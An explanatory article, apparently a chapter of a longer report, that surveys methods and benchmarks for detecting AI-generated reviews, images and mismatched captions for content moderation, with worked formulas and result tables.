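These results are much better than the arithmetic on perplexity would suggest, and they show that detectors can identify generated reviews from text. They are also close to a best case, because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's threshold using the same texts on which they measured its errors. For Pangram, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the threshold for restaurant reviews was 0.0021. Its average score for generated restaurant reviews was only 0.80 to 0.89 above its average for human ones, which suggests that an ordinary threshold of 0.5 would miss between a tenth and a fifth of the generated reviews. A platform that buys the detector would need its own labelled reviews to find a better threshold.

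The samples are also small. Only about 30 of the restaurant reviews had fewer than 50 words, so one miss changes the rate by more than three percentage points. At least one short "generated" text in the wider collection is a chatbot's refusal to write a joke, which nobody would post as a review. Jabarian and Imas don't report results for non-native writers.

Even if Pangram's error rates on short reviews are accurate, they lead to many wrong flags when few reviews are generated. Suppose 100 of 10,000 short restaurant reviews are generated. Pangram would catch about 97 or 98 of them and wrongly flag about 248 human-written ones, so 28% of its flags would be correct.

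Detection rates also depend on which model generated the text. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, across all the types of text, Originality.ai missed 3% of passages by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 16% by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 37% by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A platform's recall could therefore fall sharply if fraudsters switched chatbots, even if its own software stayed the same.

Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the same three products on text from newer models. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 4%. All three caught at least 99% of passages written from a basic prompt. Commercial detectors have therefore kept up with new generators so far, at least on passages of about 500 words. However, the human passages were by established writers and poorly represent hurried posts such as restaurant complaints. Detectors can also miss considerably more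 machine-generated text when it is deliberately disguised, so the catch rates for undisguised text are a best case.

Research detectors that anyone can run do much worse. *A Measurement Perspective on Benchmarking LLM-Generated Text Detectors using Item Response Theory* (2026) tested several on 32,000 texts, a quarter of them Yelp reviews or generated equivalents. The best, DetectGPT, reached an AUC of 0.742 across all four kinds of text in the test. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen generated text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Detectors that did well on scientific papers did not necessarily do well on the other kinds of text.

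*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (2026) found that a RoBERTa classifier trained on social media posts worked best on such posts, but it still did worse on short ones. Its AUC rose by about 7.5% as posts went from 50 characters, roughly nine words, to more than 150. Accuracy differed little between platforms, and text from smaller language models was easier to detect.

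A general chatbot is not a substitute for these methods. Meng and colleagues showed 25 real and 25 generated Amazon reviews to seven chatbots from early 2025. None did better than chance, and together they caught only about 9% of the generated reviews. The 288 people who took the same test caught 36%, but they also mistook 34% of the real reviews for generated ones. Newer chatbots may do better, but a platform would need to test one before relying on it.

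Some high detection rates for fake reviews don't come from checking text alone. Toronto Metropolitan University's *Using AI to catch AI* (2025) describes a system that caught more than 97% of generated reviews, but it also used posting times and account data. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, call the evidence on detecting generated reviews inconsistent, partly because studies often use synthetic samples. Their own study of 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews compares unverified reviews with verified ones just before and after OpenAI released new models or cut prices, and finds that the unverified ones turned more negative. This is evidence of AI use across the platform, but the study doesn't classify individual reviews, so a moderator can't use it to decide which ones to remove.

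Even a perfect text detector would not settle a refund claim like the one at the Dubai café. If the customer wrote the complaint, the detector would correctly label it human-written, and the café would still have to check the photo.

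## Checking the image alone

Software can examine the photo of the spilled drinks from the Dubai café without reading the complaint that came with it. Some detectors look for traces that generation leaves in the pixels. Others use a pretrained encoder to turn the image into an embedding, then classify the embedding. A vision-language model can also judge whether the scene is plausible. Platforms shrink and recompress most uploads, which damages the pixel traces far more than it changes what the picture shows.

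### Traces in noise and frequency

A camera sensor adds a little random noise to every pixel. Many image generators instead compute a small version of the picture and enlarge it in steps, which ties neighbouring pixels together. This is invisible to the eye, so detectors subtract the visible content and examine what remains, called the residual. One way to do this is to shrink the image to half its size, enlarge it again and subtract:

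Residual = image − enlarge(shrink(image))

Suppose four neighbouring pixels in a camera photo have brightness values of 100, 104, 98 and 103. Averaging them in pairs and using each average twice gives 102, 102, 100.5 and 100.5. Subtracting these from the original values leaves a residual of −2, +2, −2.5 and +2.5. If a generator had made the row by repeating each of two pixels, the values might be 102, 102, 100 and 100, and the residual would be zero. Real generators blend pixels much more smoothly, so a detector has to combine slight differences across thousands of pixels. NPR, a widely tested detector, looks for these differences within two-by-two squares of pixels.

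Frequency analysis looks for similar traces across the whole picture. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves, from broad ones that capture the shading of a wall to fine ones that capture the weave of a napkin. Generated images can have unusual amounts of fine waves. In *AIGI-26*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a small detector that combines residuals, colour differences and frequency patterns. They trained it on 12,660 images, and it classified 88.5% of about 240,000 others correctly. Accuracy was 70.6% with the frequency part alone and 80.9% with that part removed.

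### Features from a pretrained encoder

Encoders such as CLIP learned from huge collections of pictures before anyone used them to find fakes. A developer can leave the encoder unchanged and train only a small classifier on its embeddings. The simplest version multiplies each number in the embedding z by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

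P(generated) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · z + b)))

Training adjusts only w and b, so the classifier is less able to memorise the quirks of one generator. In *TrueFake*, Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025) trained several detectors on fakes from two generators and tested them on fakes from eight. CLIP-D, which also trains only w and b, caught at least 84% of the images from every generator. NPR caught all the images from the two generators it had trained on, but between 2% and 86% of those from each of the others.

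### Implausible content

A moderator can ask a vision-language model whether a picture is real. The model's answer may be based on flaws in details such as a hand or a sign, or on knowledge of events. In *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed several models a fake picture of the Hollywood sign on fire. Moonshot's Kimi-K3 labeled it fake, partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol labeled it real because the lighting and terrain looked right.

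These explanations are easier for a moderator to use than a score, but they are weak evidence. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the visual cues models cited matched their verdicts rather than the image's true origin.

### What uploading does to the evidence

JPEG compression represents each small block of an image as a mix of coarse and fine patterns, then rounds the fine ones most heavily. *FAIR* (2026) calls it a low-pass filter that destroys fine texture. Resizing merges neighbouring pixels, which overwrites the relationships between them that NPR measures.

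To measure the damage, Dell'Anna and colleagues uploaded 60,000 images to each of three platforms and downloaded them again. Facebook shrank images wider than 720 pixels, X shrank those wider than 1,200, and Telegram shrank those taller than 800. Facebook also compressed images the most, with JPEG quality as low as 61 out of 100, compared with 87 on X and 85 on Telegram. The table shows the share of generated images that each of three detectors caught. P2G also relies on CLIP.

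| Generator | Detector | Before upload | Facebook | Telegram | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | NPR | 86% | 3% | 5% | 18% |
| FLUX.1 | CLIP-D | 98% | 91% | 98% | 98% |
| FLUX.1 | P2G | 93% | 82% | 80% | 81% |
| StyleGAN2 | NPR | 100% | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| StyleGAN2 | CLIP-D | 94% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| StyleGAN2 | P2G | 93% | 2% | 7% | 17% |

X does not alter images of up to 768 by 768 pixels, so it serves as a control. NPR detected 43% of the small Stable Diffusion 1.5 images both before upload and after posting to X, but only 8% after posting to Facebook, so Facebook's processing clearly caused the drop.

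P2G's collapse on StyleGAN2 shows that a pretrained encoder does not guarantee reliable detection. CLIP-D's training included JPEG-compressed images, while P2G's did not. A detector that uses frequencies can still handle compression if its developers prepare for it. *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) describes one whose balanced accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 96.2% at JPEG quality 60. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of authentic images that a detector does not flag, so guessing scores 50%.

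Recompression can also produce false alarms. MISLNet, another detector in the *TrueFake* test, wrongly flagged 1% of authentic portraits before upload and 59% after they were uploaded to Facebook. Even CLIP-D's rate rose from 5% to 21%. A platform should therefore set its threshold using images that have been through its own upload process.

Some published compression tests are misleading because their real images are JPEGs and their fakes are uncompressed. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) found that this mismatch made one detector appear to improve under compression.

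A vision-language model that judges a picture by what it shows should lose less accuracy when the picture is shrunk, since a burning Hollywood sign is still recognisable at 720 pixels. But small mistakes in fingers or lettering may disappear. A claimant can also photograph a fake on a screen, which gives the picture real camera noise. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) introduced a test set that includes re-photographed and scanned images, as well as images shared repeatedly online. When Yu and colleagues ran the encoder-based detector B-Free on that set, it caught 48% of the generated images, compared with 94% in a set of clean generator output. The two sets contain different pictures, so sharing and re-photographing may not explain the whole gap.

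### The CONVEX dataset

CONVEX consists of images and videos that people posted on X. Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026), in *The Synthetic Media Shift*, built it from Community Notes, a feature of X that lets users write corrections to misleading posts and rate each other's corrections. They started with 1.8 million notes from January 2021 to January 2026, kept those that mentioned an image or video, and retrieved the posts that were still available. This left over 150,000 pairs of a post and a note, 66,135 with images and 86,131 with videos.

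Miscaptioned photos account for 60.2% of the image pairs, edited pictures for 23.3% and generated ones for 16.3%. Among the videos, 75.6% are miscaptioned, 9.3% edited and 12.8% generated.

There were too many posts to label by hand, so Chrysidis and colleagues searched each note for phrases such as "reused photo", "photoshopped" or "AI-generated". They also gave the post, its image or video, and the note to Gemma 3, a vision-language model from Google, and prompted it to choose a category. If the two labels differed, they prompted Gemma again with the keyword label as a hint, then took a majority vote of the three labels. A manual check of 600 pairs, 100 for each category of image and video, confirmed 91% of the labels for generated images, 95% for edited ones and 92% for miscaptioned ones. For videos, it confirmed between 87% and 91%.

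These labels are good enough for broad trends, but they make the detectors' scores less certain. If 9% of the images labelled as generated are really something else, a perfect detector would have a measured recall of about 91%. Raters agreed on a note for only about 30% of the image posts, so most labels depend on notes without that agreement. Some notes cite an answer from Grok or ChatGPT as proof that an image is fake, which makes the labels slightly circular. This can't affect many labels, because fewer than 10% of the notes on generated images name a specific AI system.

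The dataset also shows why a platform would want an automated check. Generated images were on average 1.56 times as common among each month's most popular 1% of image posts as among all image posts. The first note typically took 11.7 hours to appear on a generated image, compared with 9.4 hours on a miscaptioned photo.

### How six detectors did on CONVEX

Chrysidis and colleagues tested three specialised detectors and three vision-language models without further training. The three detectors are SPAI, which analyses frequencies, and RINE and B-Free, which use pretrained encoders. The test set included all 10,866 images from 2023 to 2025 that the team had labelled as generated. An equal number of miscaptioned photos from the same years served as the authentic class.

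| Detector | Type | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAI | Specialised | 41.5% | 24.7% | 62.9% | 58.3% |
| RINE | Specialised | 52.8% | 30.5% | 63.8% | 61.0% |
| B-Free | Specialised | 52.7% | 27.8% | 65.7% | 62.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Vision-language | 70.2% | 31.0% | 69.5% | 69.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Vision-language | 52.3% | 21.2% | 71.4% | 65.5% |
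| GPT-5-mini | Vision-language | 55.0% | 15.1% | 78.6% | 69.9% |

None of these is good enough to remove posts automatically. GPT-5-mini has the best accuracy and the fewest false alarms, but it still misses 45% of the generated images. Gemma 3 catches more but flags nearly a third of the authentic photos. Its score may also be slightly inflated, because Gemma helped to label the data.

Recall fell steadily as the images became newer:

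| Detector | Recall, early 2023 | Recall, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| RINE | 74.7% | 39.3% |
| B-Free | 70.7% | 41.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82.2% | 62.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 61.1% | 45.7% |

False-positive rates stayed fairly stable, so the detectors mainly lost their ability to recognise generated images. RINE's accuracy in late 2025 was 54.0%. If that half-year had equal numbers of generated and authentic images, RINE flagged about 31% of the authentic ones, which is not much lower than its recall.

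Chrysidis and colleagues attribute the fall to better image generators. For the vision-language models, part of the fall could have another cause, since their training data may have included some of the older fakes. For the specialised detectors, the results in *AIGI-26* support Chrysidis and colleagues' explanation. Ding and colleagues ran 15 published detectors, as released, on images from 26 generators of 2025 and 2026, and none exceeded 55.4% accuracy. One of them, AIDE, caught 0.1% of the generated images as released and 88.2% after retraining on a small sample from those generators.

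Retraining didn't solve the problem for long. On *DailyBench*, a separate collection of recent images, the retrained AIDE scored 52.3%, and Ding and colleagues' detector fell from 88.5% to 69.8%. A platform would have to keep collecting new fakes, preferably from its own uploads.

### Pictures that fool one kind of detector

Four generated images from CONVEX show how the errors differ. All six detectors recognised the first, a picture from 2023. The second, which shows the pope with a rainbow flag, has few visible flaws. All three specialised detectors classified it as authentic, but the vision-language models recognised it as generated, probably because the scene is unlikely.

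The third picture, meant to show former US president Joe Biden, had the opposite result. The specialised detectors flagged it as generated, while the vision-language models classified it as real. Chrysidis and colleagues suggest that the scene looks ordinary to a model that doesn't recognise Biden. Most of the detectors missed the fourth picture, which resembles a worn historical photograph. Its apparent age may hide the pixel traces and leave few details that look wrong to a model. Each explanation is a guess from a single example, but both fit the way the two types of detector work.

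All six detectors received the image without the post's text. A caption naming Biden might have helped with the third picture. Yu and colleagues found this effect when they cropped 126 screenshots and posts down to the fake picture. Cropping raised the average recall of specialised visual detectors by 5 percentage points but lowered that of general vision-language models by 12.8 points. Some crops removed watermarks or AI labels, which are easy clues, while others removed only a claim. For example, GPT-5.6-sol flagged a post about two cricketers celebrating at the 2026 final as doubtful because they might not have appeared there together, but it classified the same pictures as real without the caption.

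### Newer models

The vision-language models in the CONVEX test were fairly small or fast ones from 2025. *WildAIGC-Bench*, from October 2026, covers stronger ones. It contains 600 generated or AI-edited images that circulated online and 638 authentic photographs of similar subjects. Most of the 600 were documented by fact-checkers, news reports or the people who made them. The table gives results for five of the 24 detectors on the cropped images.

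| Detector | Type | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | General vision-language | 60.0% | 1.6% | 79.2% |
| Kimi-K3 | General vision-language | 57.3% | 3.1% | 77.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | General vision-language | 40.5% | 1.7% | 69.4% |
| UniGenDet | Specialised vision-language | 45.0% | 9.6% | 67.7% |
| B-Free | Specialised visual | 36.3% | 3.1% | 66.6% |

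The false-positive rates are much lower than on CONVEX, but nearly 90% of the authentic photographs come from five news sites. Professional press photos are probably easier to recognise as authentic than blurry, casual snapshots. Recall is more concerning, since even the best of these five detectors missed 40% of the fakes. At least three quarters of the 24 detectors missed the same 222 images.

Flagging an image when either Gemini or B-Free classifies it as fake would raise recall to about 73%, because B-Free caught 79 of the 240 fakes that Gemini missed. The false-positive rate would be at most 4.7%, the sum of the two detectors' individual rates.

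Scores can be very different on simpler pictures. On Kim and colleagues' portraits, GPT-5.6-sol reached 92.8% balanced accuracy, ahead of the 88.5% average for people in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 generated portraits but also flagged 22.7% of the real ones. The task was narrow, with clean portraits from two 2025 generators and four labelled examples shown beforehand. When the test was repeated with different examples, the average model's answer changed at least once for about a quarter of the portraits.

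Detectors also often miss fake documents, which matters for refund claims backed by a receipt. In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested four recent specialised detectors that had scored above 90% on older image collections. The detectors were between 57% and 83% accurate on pictures from GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. Two of the four caught fewer than half of GPT Image 2's fake documents, receipts, tables and web pages.

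### Small edits

A small edit leaves little for any of these methods to find. In one case from *WildAIGC-Bench*, someone reportedly used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photo of a storefront, then submitted it as proof that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 detectors both flagged the edited photo and accepted the original. Yu and colleagues had 20 such pairs, and Gemini did best, judging both images correctly in eight of them. B-Free did so in four and GPT-5.6-sol in one.

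Detection is difficult partly because many detectors shrink the image or examine only parts of it. In this test, B-Free reduced large images to 2,048 pixels on the longest side, then examined five squares, each 504 pixels wide, in the centre and the corners. In an ordinary 4:3 phone photo, those squares cover about 40% of the picture. A patch of generated mould on a real loaf could lie entirely outside them. Checking every part of the photo would fix that, but it would also give the detector more chances to raise a false alarm.

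### Authentic photos with false captions

Better detectors of generated images would still miss most of the misleading posts in CONVEX. Of its image posts, 60.2% are miscaptioned, 23.3% are edited and 16.3% are generated. A perfect detector of generated images would flag the generated ones and correctly pass the miscaptioned ones. CONVEX covers posts that X users thought worth correcting, so the proportions may differ for reviews or refund claims.

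With GPT-5-mini's error rates, the detector would catch about 90 of the generated images and also flag about 91 of the miscaptioned photos. Those 91 posts are misleading, but the flags would be wrong because the photos are real, and anyone who had the original photo could successfully contest them. Finding out what is wrong with these posts requires comparing each photo with its caption.

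## Checking whether text and image agree

A consistency check can be as simple as comparing the text's embedding with the image's, or as thorough as searching the web for the photo's first appearance. A mismatch may mean something is wrong with a post, but it doesn't show that a model generated any of it.

### Comparing embeddings

The cheapest check is the cosine similarity between the text's embedding, t, and the image's embedding, v:

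cos(t, v) = (t · v) / (|t| × |v|)

To get t · v, the software multiplies the two embeddings number by number and adds the results. The length |t| is the square root of the sum of t's squared numbers. Suppose a review of a ramen restaurant has the embedding (2, 1, 2), a photo of ramen has (1, 2, 2), and a photo of a car park has (2, −2, −1). Each has length 3. The review's similarity to the ramen photo is (2 + 2 + 4) / 9 ≈ 0.89, and its similarity to the car park photo is (4 − 2 − 2) / 9 = 0.

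Real CLIP embeddings have 512 or 768 numbers, depending on the version, and the scores of matched and mismatched pairs are much closer together.

A single score also doesn't show a moderator which word clashes with the picture. *Extract Free Dense Misalignment from CLIP* (2024) proposes a method that uses CLIP's internal calculations to estimate how much each word raises or lowers the score, then flags the words that lower it most. In a complaint like the one to the Dubai café, it might flag "boba".

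### Why mismatch looked like the right signal

Reusing an unaltered photo out of context is one of the easiest and most common ways to mislead people with pictures, as the survey *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking* (2023) notes. But researchers had few labelled examples, so they made their own by giving real news photos the wrong captions. At first they shuffled the captions at random, and later they used software to pick wrong captions that were similar to the right ones.

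NewsCLIPpings is the best-known dataset of matched and mismatched news photos and captions. *Similarity over Factuality* (Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) used a version with 85,360 pairs. Half are correct pairs from USA Today, The Washington Post, the BBC and The Guardian. In the other half, the photo or caption comes from a different story but resembles the right one, for example because it involves the same person or a similar place.

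Every false pair in such a dataset is a mismatch, so a detector can do well by learning only to spot mismatches. Papadopoulos and colleagues gave a small neural network only the cosine similarity between the text and image in each pair. It classified 80.7% of the pairs correctly, outperforming some far more elaborate detectors.

Detectors that check whether text and image agree did worse when the false captions were made by changing a name, date or place in the correct caption. That makes sense, because replacing "Lisbon" with "Porto" in a caption about a tram leaves most of its meaning intact, and the photo fits either city.

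Researchers also applied the search for mismatches to generated text. DIDAN, an early detector described in the survey *Detecting Multimedia Generated by Large AI Models* (Lin, Gupta and colleagues, 2024), looks for conflicts between machine-altered news articles and the authentic photos that accompany them. A language model that has not received the photo can easily produce text that contradicts it.

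### Training on matched and mismatched pairs

*Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation* (2023) introduced HAMMER, a detector that learns from its training data how to tell whether text and image agree, instead of using CLIP's measure of agreement. That data, DGM4, contains about 230,000 news items, many with a swapped or altered face, changed words in the caption, or both. The researchers edited pictures and captions separately, so the two often don't match. *Beyond Artificial Misalignment* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photo of Donald Trump making a speech beside a caption about Joe Biden performing at a concert.

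HAMMER has one encoder for images and another for text. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of a matching pair together and pushes the others apart. In its usual form, the training tries to minimise this loss:

Loss = −ln [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ/τ)]

Here s⁺ is the image's similarity to its own caption, the sum runs over all the captions in the comparison, including the image's own, and τ controls how sharply differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose τ is 0.1 and an image has a similarity of 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 to two others. The loss is about 0.41. If training raises the first similarity to 0.5, the loss falls to about 0.07. HAMMER treats only untouched pairs as matches, so a pair with a swapped face counts as a mismatch even if the rest of the photo fits the caption.

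A second stage, called cross-attention, relates individual words to individual parts of the image. HAMMER then gives four outputs: whether the item is fake, the type of manipulation, a box around the altered face, and the altered words. *Detecting and Grounding Multi-Modal Media Manipulation and Beyond* (2023) presents a later version, HAMMER++, which also aligns small patches of the image during the contrastive stage. This helps with small edits.

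HAMMER trains these outputs directly on the labels, so it can use any cue that separates fake items from authentic ones, such as odd skin texture around a swapped face, even if the caption matches the picture.

### Fakes with a matching caption

A competent forger who swaps a face in a photo would also rewrite the caption to match. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a dataset called MDSM on that assumption in *The Coherence Trap* (2025). They started with over 2.1 million news items and kept those with a face in the photo and a person's name in the text. In some photos they replaced the largest face with a celebrity's, and in others they changed the person's expression or apparent age. They then gave Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba, the edited photo and the names of the people in it, and had it write matching text. For example, when they replaced Trump's face with that of the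 Irish politician Micheál Martin, the new text was about Martin.

Other fakes in MDSM keep the original caption, with the name changed if the face was swapped, or pair an untouched photo with invented text. MDSM has 441,423 pairs, including the authentic ones.

The results in *The Coherence Trap* don't support its claim that learning to spot inconsistencies, as HAMMER does, is "ineffective in MDSM where images and text are well-matched already". The table gives the accuracy of five detectors trained on Guardian items from each dataset. "Other outlets" is the average accuracy for USA Today, The Washington Post and the BBC, which both datasets include.

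| Detector | MDSM, Guardian | DGM4, Guardian | MDSM, other outlets | DGM4, other outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMMER | 78.5% | 78.3% | 77.1% | 61.2% |
| HAMMER++ | 81.0% | 79.1% | 77.3% | 61.1% |
| ViLT | 85.3% | 68.3% | 76.3% | 50.9% |
| FKA-Owl | 92.6% | 83.0% | 82.5% | 68.3% |
| AMD | 91.4% | 84.6% | 88.4% | 71.1% |

HAMMER is as accurate on MDSM's Guardian items as on DGM4's, and 16 points more accurate on MDSM for the other outlets that both datasets include. If matching captions defeated it, its accuracy should be much lower on MDSM. It does drop to 61.9% on New York Times items, but DGM4 has none to compare them with. The paper's claim that detectors built on large pretrained models do better is better supported. FKA-Owl and AMD, which are both built on such models, beat HAMMER by about 13 points on MDSM's Guardian items and by about 5 or 6 on DGM4's.

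High accuracy could still hide a failure, because accuracy depends on how many of the items are fake. About two thirds of DGM4 is manipulated (152,574 of 230,000 items, by Lin and colleagues' count), so a program that flagged every item as fake would score 66%. MDSM probably has an even larger share of fakes. Seven general vision-language models not trained on the task scored between 22% and 41% on its Guardian items. Scores that far below 50% make sense if most items are fake and the models usually label them real. Reversing every verdict of the lowest scorer, LLaVA, would give 78.2%, assuming that all its answers were valid. HAMMER's 78.5% may therefore be little better than flagging everything.

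The datasets also differ in their editing software, in who or what wrote the false text, and in the types of manipulation they distinguish. HAMMER's score for identifying the manipulation type falls from 66.8 on DGM4 to 52.4 on MDSM. This drop might reflect the predicted weakness or only the different categories. A direct test would run HAMMER on each swapped face twice, once with the old name in the caption and once with the new one.

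AMD, the detector that Zhang, Wang and colleagues built for MDSM, relies more on signs of editing. It builds on Florence-2, a small vision-language model. With ordinary fine-tuning on Guardian items, Florence-2 averages 82.3% across all five outlets in MDSM. AMD adds "artifact tokens", extra inputs trained to collect traces of manipulation before the model gives its answer. These raise the average to 87.7%, and AMD's other additions bring it to only 88.2%. This supports the practical side of the paper's argument, that a detector gains a lot by looking for traces of editing when the caption fits the picture. But every item in MDSM involves a named person's face, so the scores may not carry over to photos of other subjects, such as food.

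### Names, places and dates

A more specific check extracts the names in the text and tests each one against the picture. SNIFFER, a detector that Papadopoulos and colleagues used for comparison, uses a Google tool to get the names of people and things in a photo, then has a language model compare them with the caption.

Shen and colleagues use a reference library of celebrities instead. Each entry contains pictures of the person and their gender, birth year, occupation and main achievements. Their detector, RamDG, looks up every name in the caption, adds the written facts to the text, and combines features from the reference pictures with those from the post's photo. If a caption said that Lionel Messi won the Nobel Prize in Literature, the detector could compare that claim with an entry describing him as a footballer.

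They tested RamDG on SAMM, a dataset of 260,970 news items in which, as in MDSM, the false text agrees with the altered face. It was 2.06% more accurate than the best earlier method. The gain may be modest partly because a forger who changes both the face and the name passes the most obvious test, since the new face matches the new name. The only remaining conflict is between the person's biography and the story, and a story about one politician's speech often fits another politician equally well.

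Places and dates are harder to check because most photos show neither. A flooded street from 2019 may look just like one from this week. Restaurant reviews rarely name anyone famous, but a platform could build similar entries from each restaurant's menu and listing photos. It could then easily question a review that praises a rooftop terrace if the restaurant is in a basement.

### Applying world knowledge

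Sometimes every name is right and the picture broadly shows the event, but one detail is impossible. Zeng, Tonglet and colleagues (2026), in *MIC*, cite a picture that supposedly showed Muslims worshipping on a road in Abuja. A Nigerian fact-checker used knowledge of the country's driving rules to show that it was AI-generated.

The researchers built MIC-Bench from New York Times photos and captions to train a model to find such errors. GPT-5.5 wrote an instruction to change one element of each photo so that it contradicted the caption, and GPT-Image-1.5 made the edit. Two people reviewed all 1,533 candidates for the test set, checking that the picture was realistic and the explanation was factually correct, and rejected 132. The final dataset has 4,406 captions, or "claims", each with its original photo and an edited copy. The edits cover nine types of error.

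| Type | Example of an edit |
|---|---|
| Clothing | Nigeria's president votes in Ghanaian ceremonial dress |
| Flag | A South African flag flies outside China's liaison office in Hong Kong |
| Gesture | Diners in Central Park in 1951 exchange an Indian namaste |
| Signage | A protester in New Delhi holds a placard in German |
| Architecture | Portuguese-style blue tiles surround a doorway in Rome |
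| Infrastructure | A Mexico City bus-lane sign stands on a Brooklyn street |
| Technology | A guard of honour in Burkina Faso carries modern Italian rifles |
| Branding | A poster for the 2014 World Cup hangs on Broadway in 1951 |
| Environment | Savanna trees grow outside a Chicago hotel |

The World Cup poster is impossible, but the placard is only unlikely, since a German visitor could have joined the protest. A detector trained on such examples may learn to treat surprising details as signs of machine generation, even though real news photos contain many of them.

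The detector, also called MIC, starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a fairly small vision-language model. It first learns from worked examples, then writes eight answers to each problem. Each answer earns the most points for the correct verdict, followed by the correct type of error, a good description of the detail, and a good explanation. Training favours the answers that score above the average of the eight.

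Zeng and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for consistent and inconsistent pairs. On this balanced test, random guessing scores about 50 and always giving the same answer scores 33. The "familiar" column gives results for test photos whose inserted elements, such as a particular country's flag, also appear in the training data, and the "new" column gives results for photos whose inserted elements don't.

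| Detector | Familiar elements | New elements |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 39.9 | 40.7 |
| SNIFFER | 46.7 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 53.9 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B before training | 58.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| MIC, worked examples only | 90.2 | 86.2 |
| MIC | 94.9 | 90.3 |

CLIP similarity is nearly useless here. At the threshold that did best on the validation data, it detects 95% of the inconsistent pairs, but only 51% of the pairs it marks as inconsistent really are, so it is marking almost everything. GPT-5.4-mini accepts many of the edited pictures, though it is a small model and a stronger one might do better. MIC loses less than five points when the inserted elements are new, so it hasn't simply memorised a list of suspicious flags and costumes.

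MIC's high scores might instead come from recognising AI edits. Every inconsistent image in MIC-Bench is an AI edit and every consistent one is an untouched photograph, so a detector could get a perfect score without reading the claims.

When Zeng and colleagues removed the claims, MIC's verdicts and explanations got worse. When they replaced the images with a black canvas, its performance fell further. These results suggest that MIC uses both the claim and the image, but it was never trained on examples without claims, and that by itself might explain why it did worse without them. Training a second model on only the images would have been a better test of how well a model can do from signs of editing alone.

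The other experiment is more convincing because both images for each claim were AI-made, so signs of AI could no longer separate them. The team used a different generator, FLUX.2-klein-9B, to make the image pairs for 200 claims. One image in each pair contained an error, and the other had a harmless addition, such as a pickup truck in Texas or a traffic cone in a New York subway yard. MIC's macro-F1 was 84.9, compared with 53.2 for GPT-5.4-mini and 34.5 for CLIP.

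MIC therefore does much more than detect editing. Some of its drop in performance from the main test may come from the change of generator, because it also did worse on FLUX pictures when the consistent images were real photographs. The control is also imperfect, because the harmless edits add an object while the others usually replace something, and a model might be able to exploit that difference.

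MIC's large lead also depends on the kind of error. The team tested MIC on 100 pairs from MiRAGeNews, a dataset of generated news. In half of them, the generator had made a mistake that people could verify, such as the wrong national flag or a police uniform from another country. MIC scored 95.0 and GPT-5.4-mini 93.0. A general model may therefore be good enough to catch the mistakes that image generators make by accident, while catching subtle, deliberate errors takes special training.

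MIC's explanations need checking even when its verdict is right. Among 30 failures the team examined, MIC missed the edit in 15. In the rest, it gave faulty evidence or named the wrong country or brand. For example, it correctly flagged a picture of a protest in Ramallah but cited a Dell shopfront that wasn't there, so the person who posted the picture could refute a moderator who repeated that explanation.

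### Looking outside the post

A model's general knowledge can't establish when a particular photo first appeared, so professional fact-checkers usually look for evidence elsewhere. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a simple automated version of this. It takes results from two web searches, one for images using the caption and one for text using the photo, and keeps the closest result of each. Together with the original post, this gives two images and two texts, which form six pairs to compare. A small neural network given all six similarity scores was 90.0% accurate on NewsCLIPpings, up from 80.7% with the original pair alone. The best earlier detector, which was much more complex, reached 90.3%.

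This works partly because the search often finds the article that the pair came from. In one correct pair, the photo and the closest web image had a similarity of 0.907. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this a shortcut, because the software never checks whether the claim is factually or logically sound. A newsroom might not mind, since a person would also check a caption by finding the original article. But the method depends on the photo having appeared in a publication that search engines cover well. A picture of someone's noodles or broken vase has probably never been online before, so an empty search result doesn't show whether the picture is genuine.

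Outside evidence matters most when the text and picture seem to agree. In *Multimodal rumor detection enhanced by external evidence and forgery features* (2026), Li and Sun cite a large-scale analysis which found that people who invent rumours often deliberately choose closely matching images. Their detector combines the post with outside evidence and frequency-domain traces of image editing, and it outperformed the usual alternatives on posts from Weibo and Twitter.

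### When the agreement is too close

If generated pictures follow their text unusually closely, a very high similarity score might itself be a warning sign. Sha, Li and colleagues (2022) found some support for this in *DE-FAKE*. They used Stable Diffusion to generate a picture for each of 2,000 captions from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday photos. The generated pictures tended to have higher CLIP similarity to the captions than the original photos did.

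Sha and colleagues compared two pictures for the same caption, which controls for some captions scoring higher than others with almost any picture. A platform's problem is harder because it has only one picture and must compare its score with a fixed threshold.

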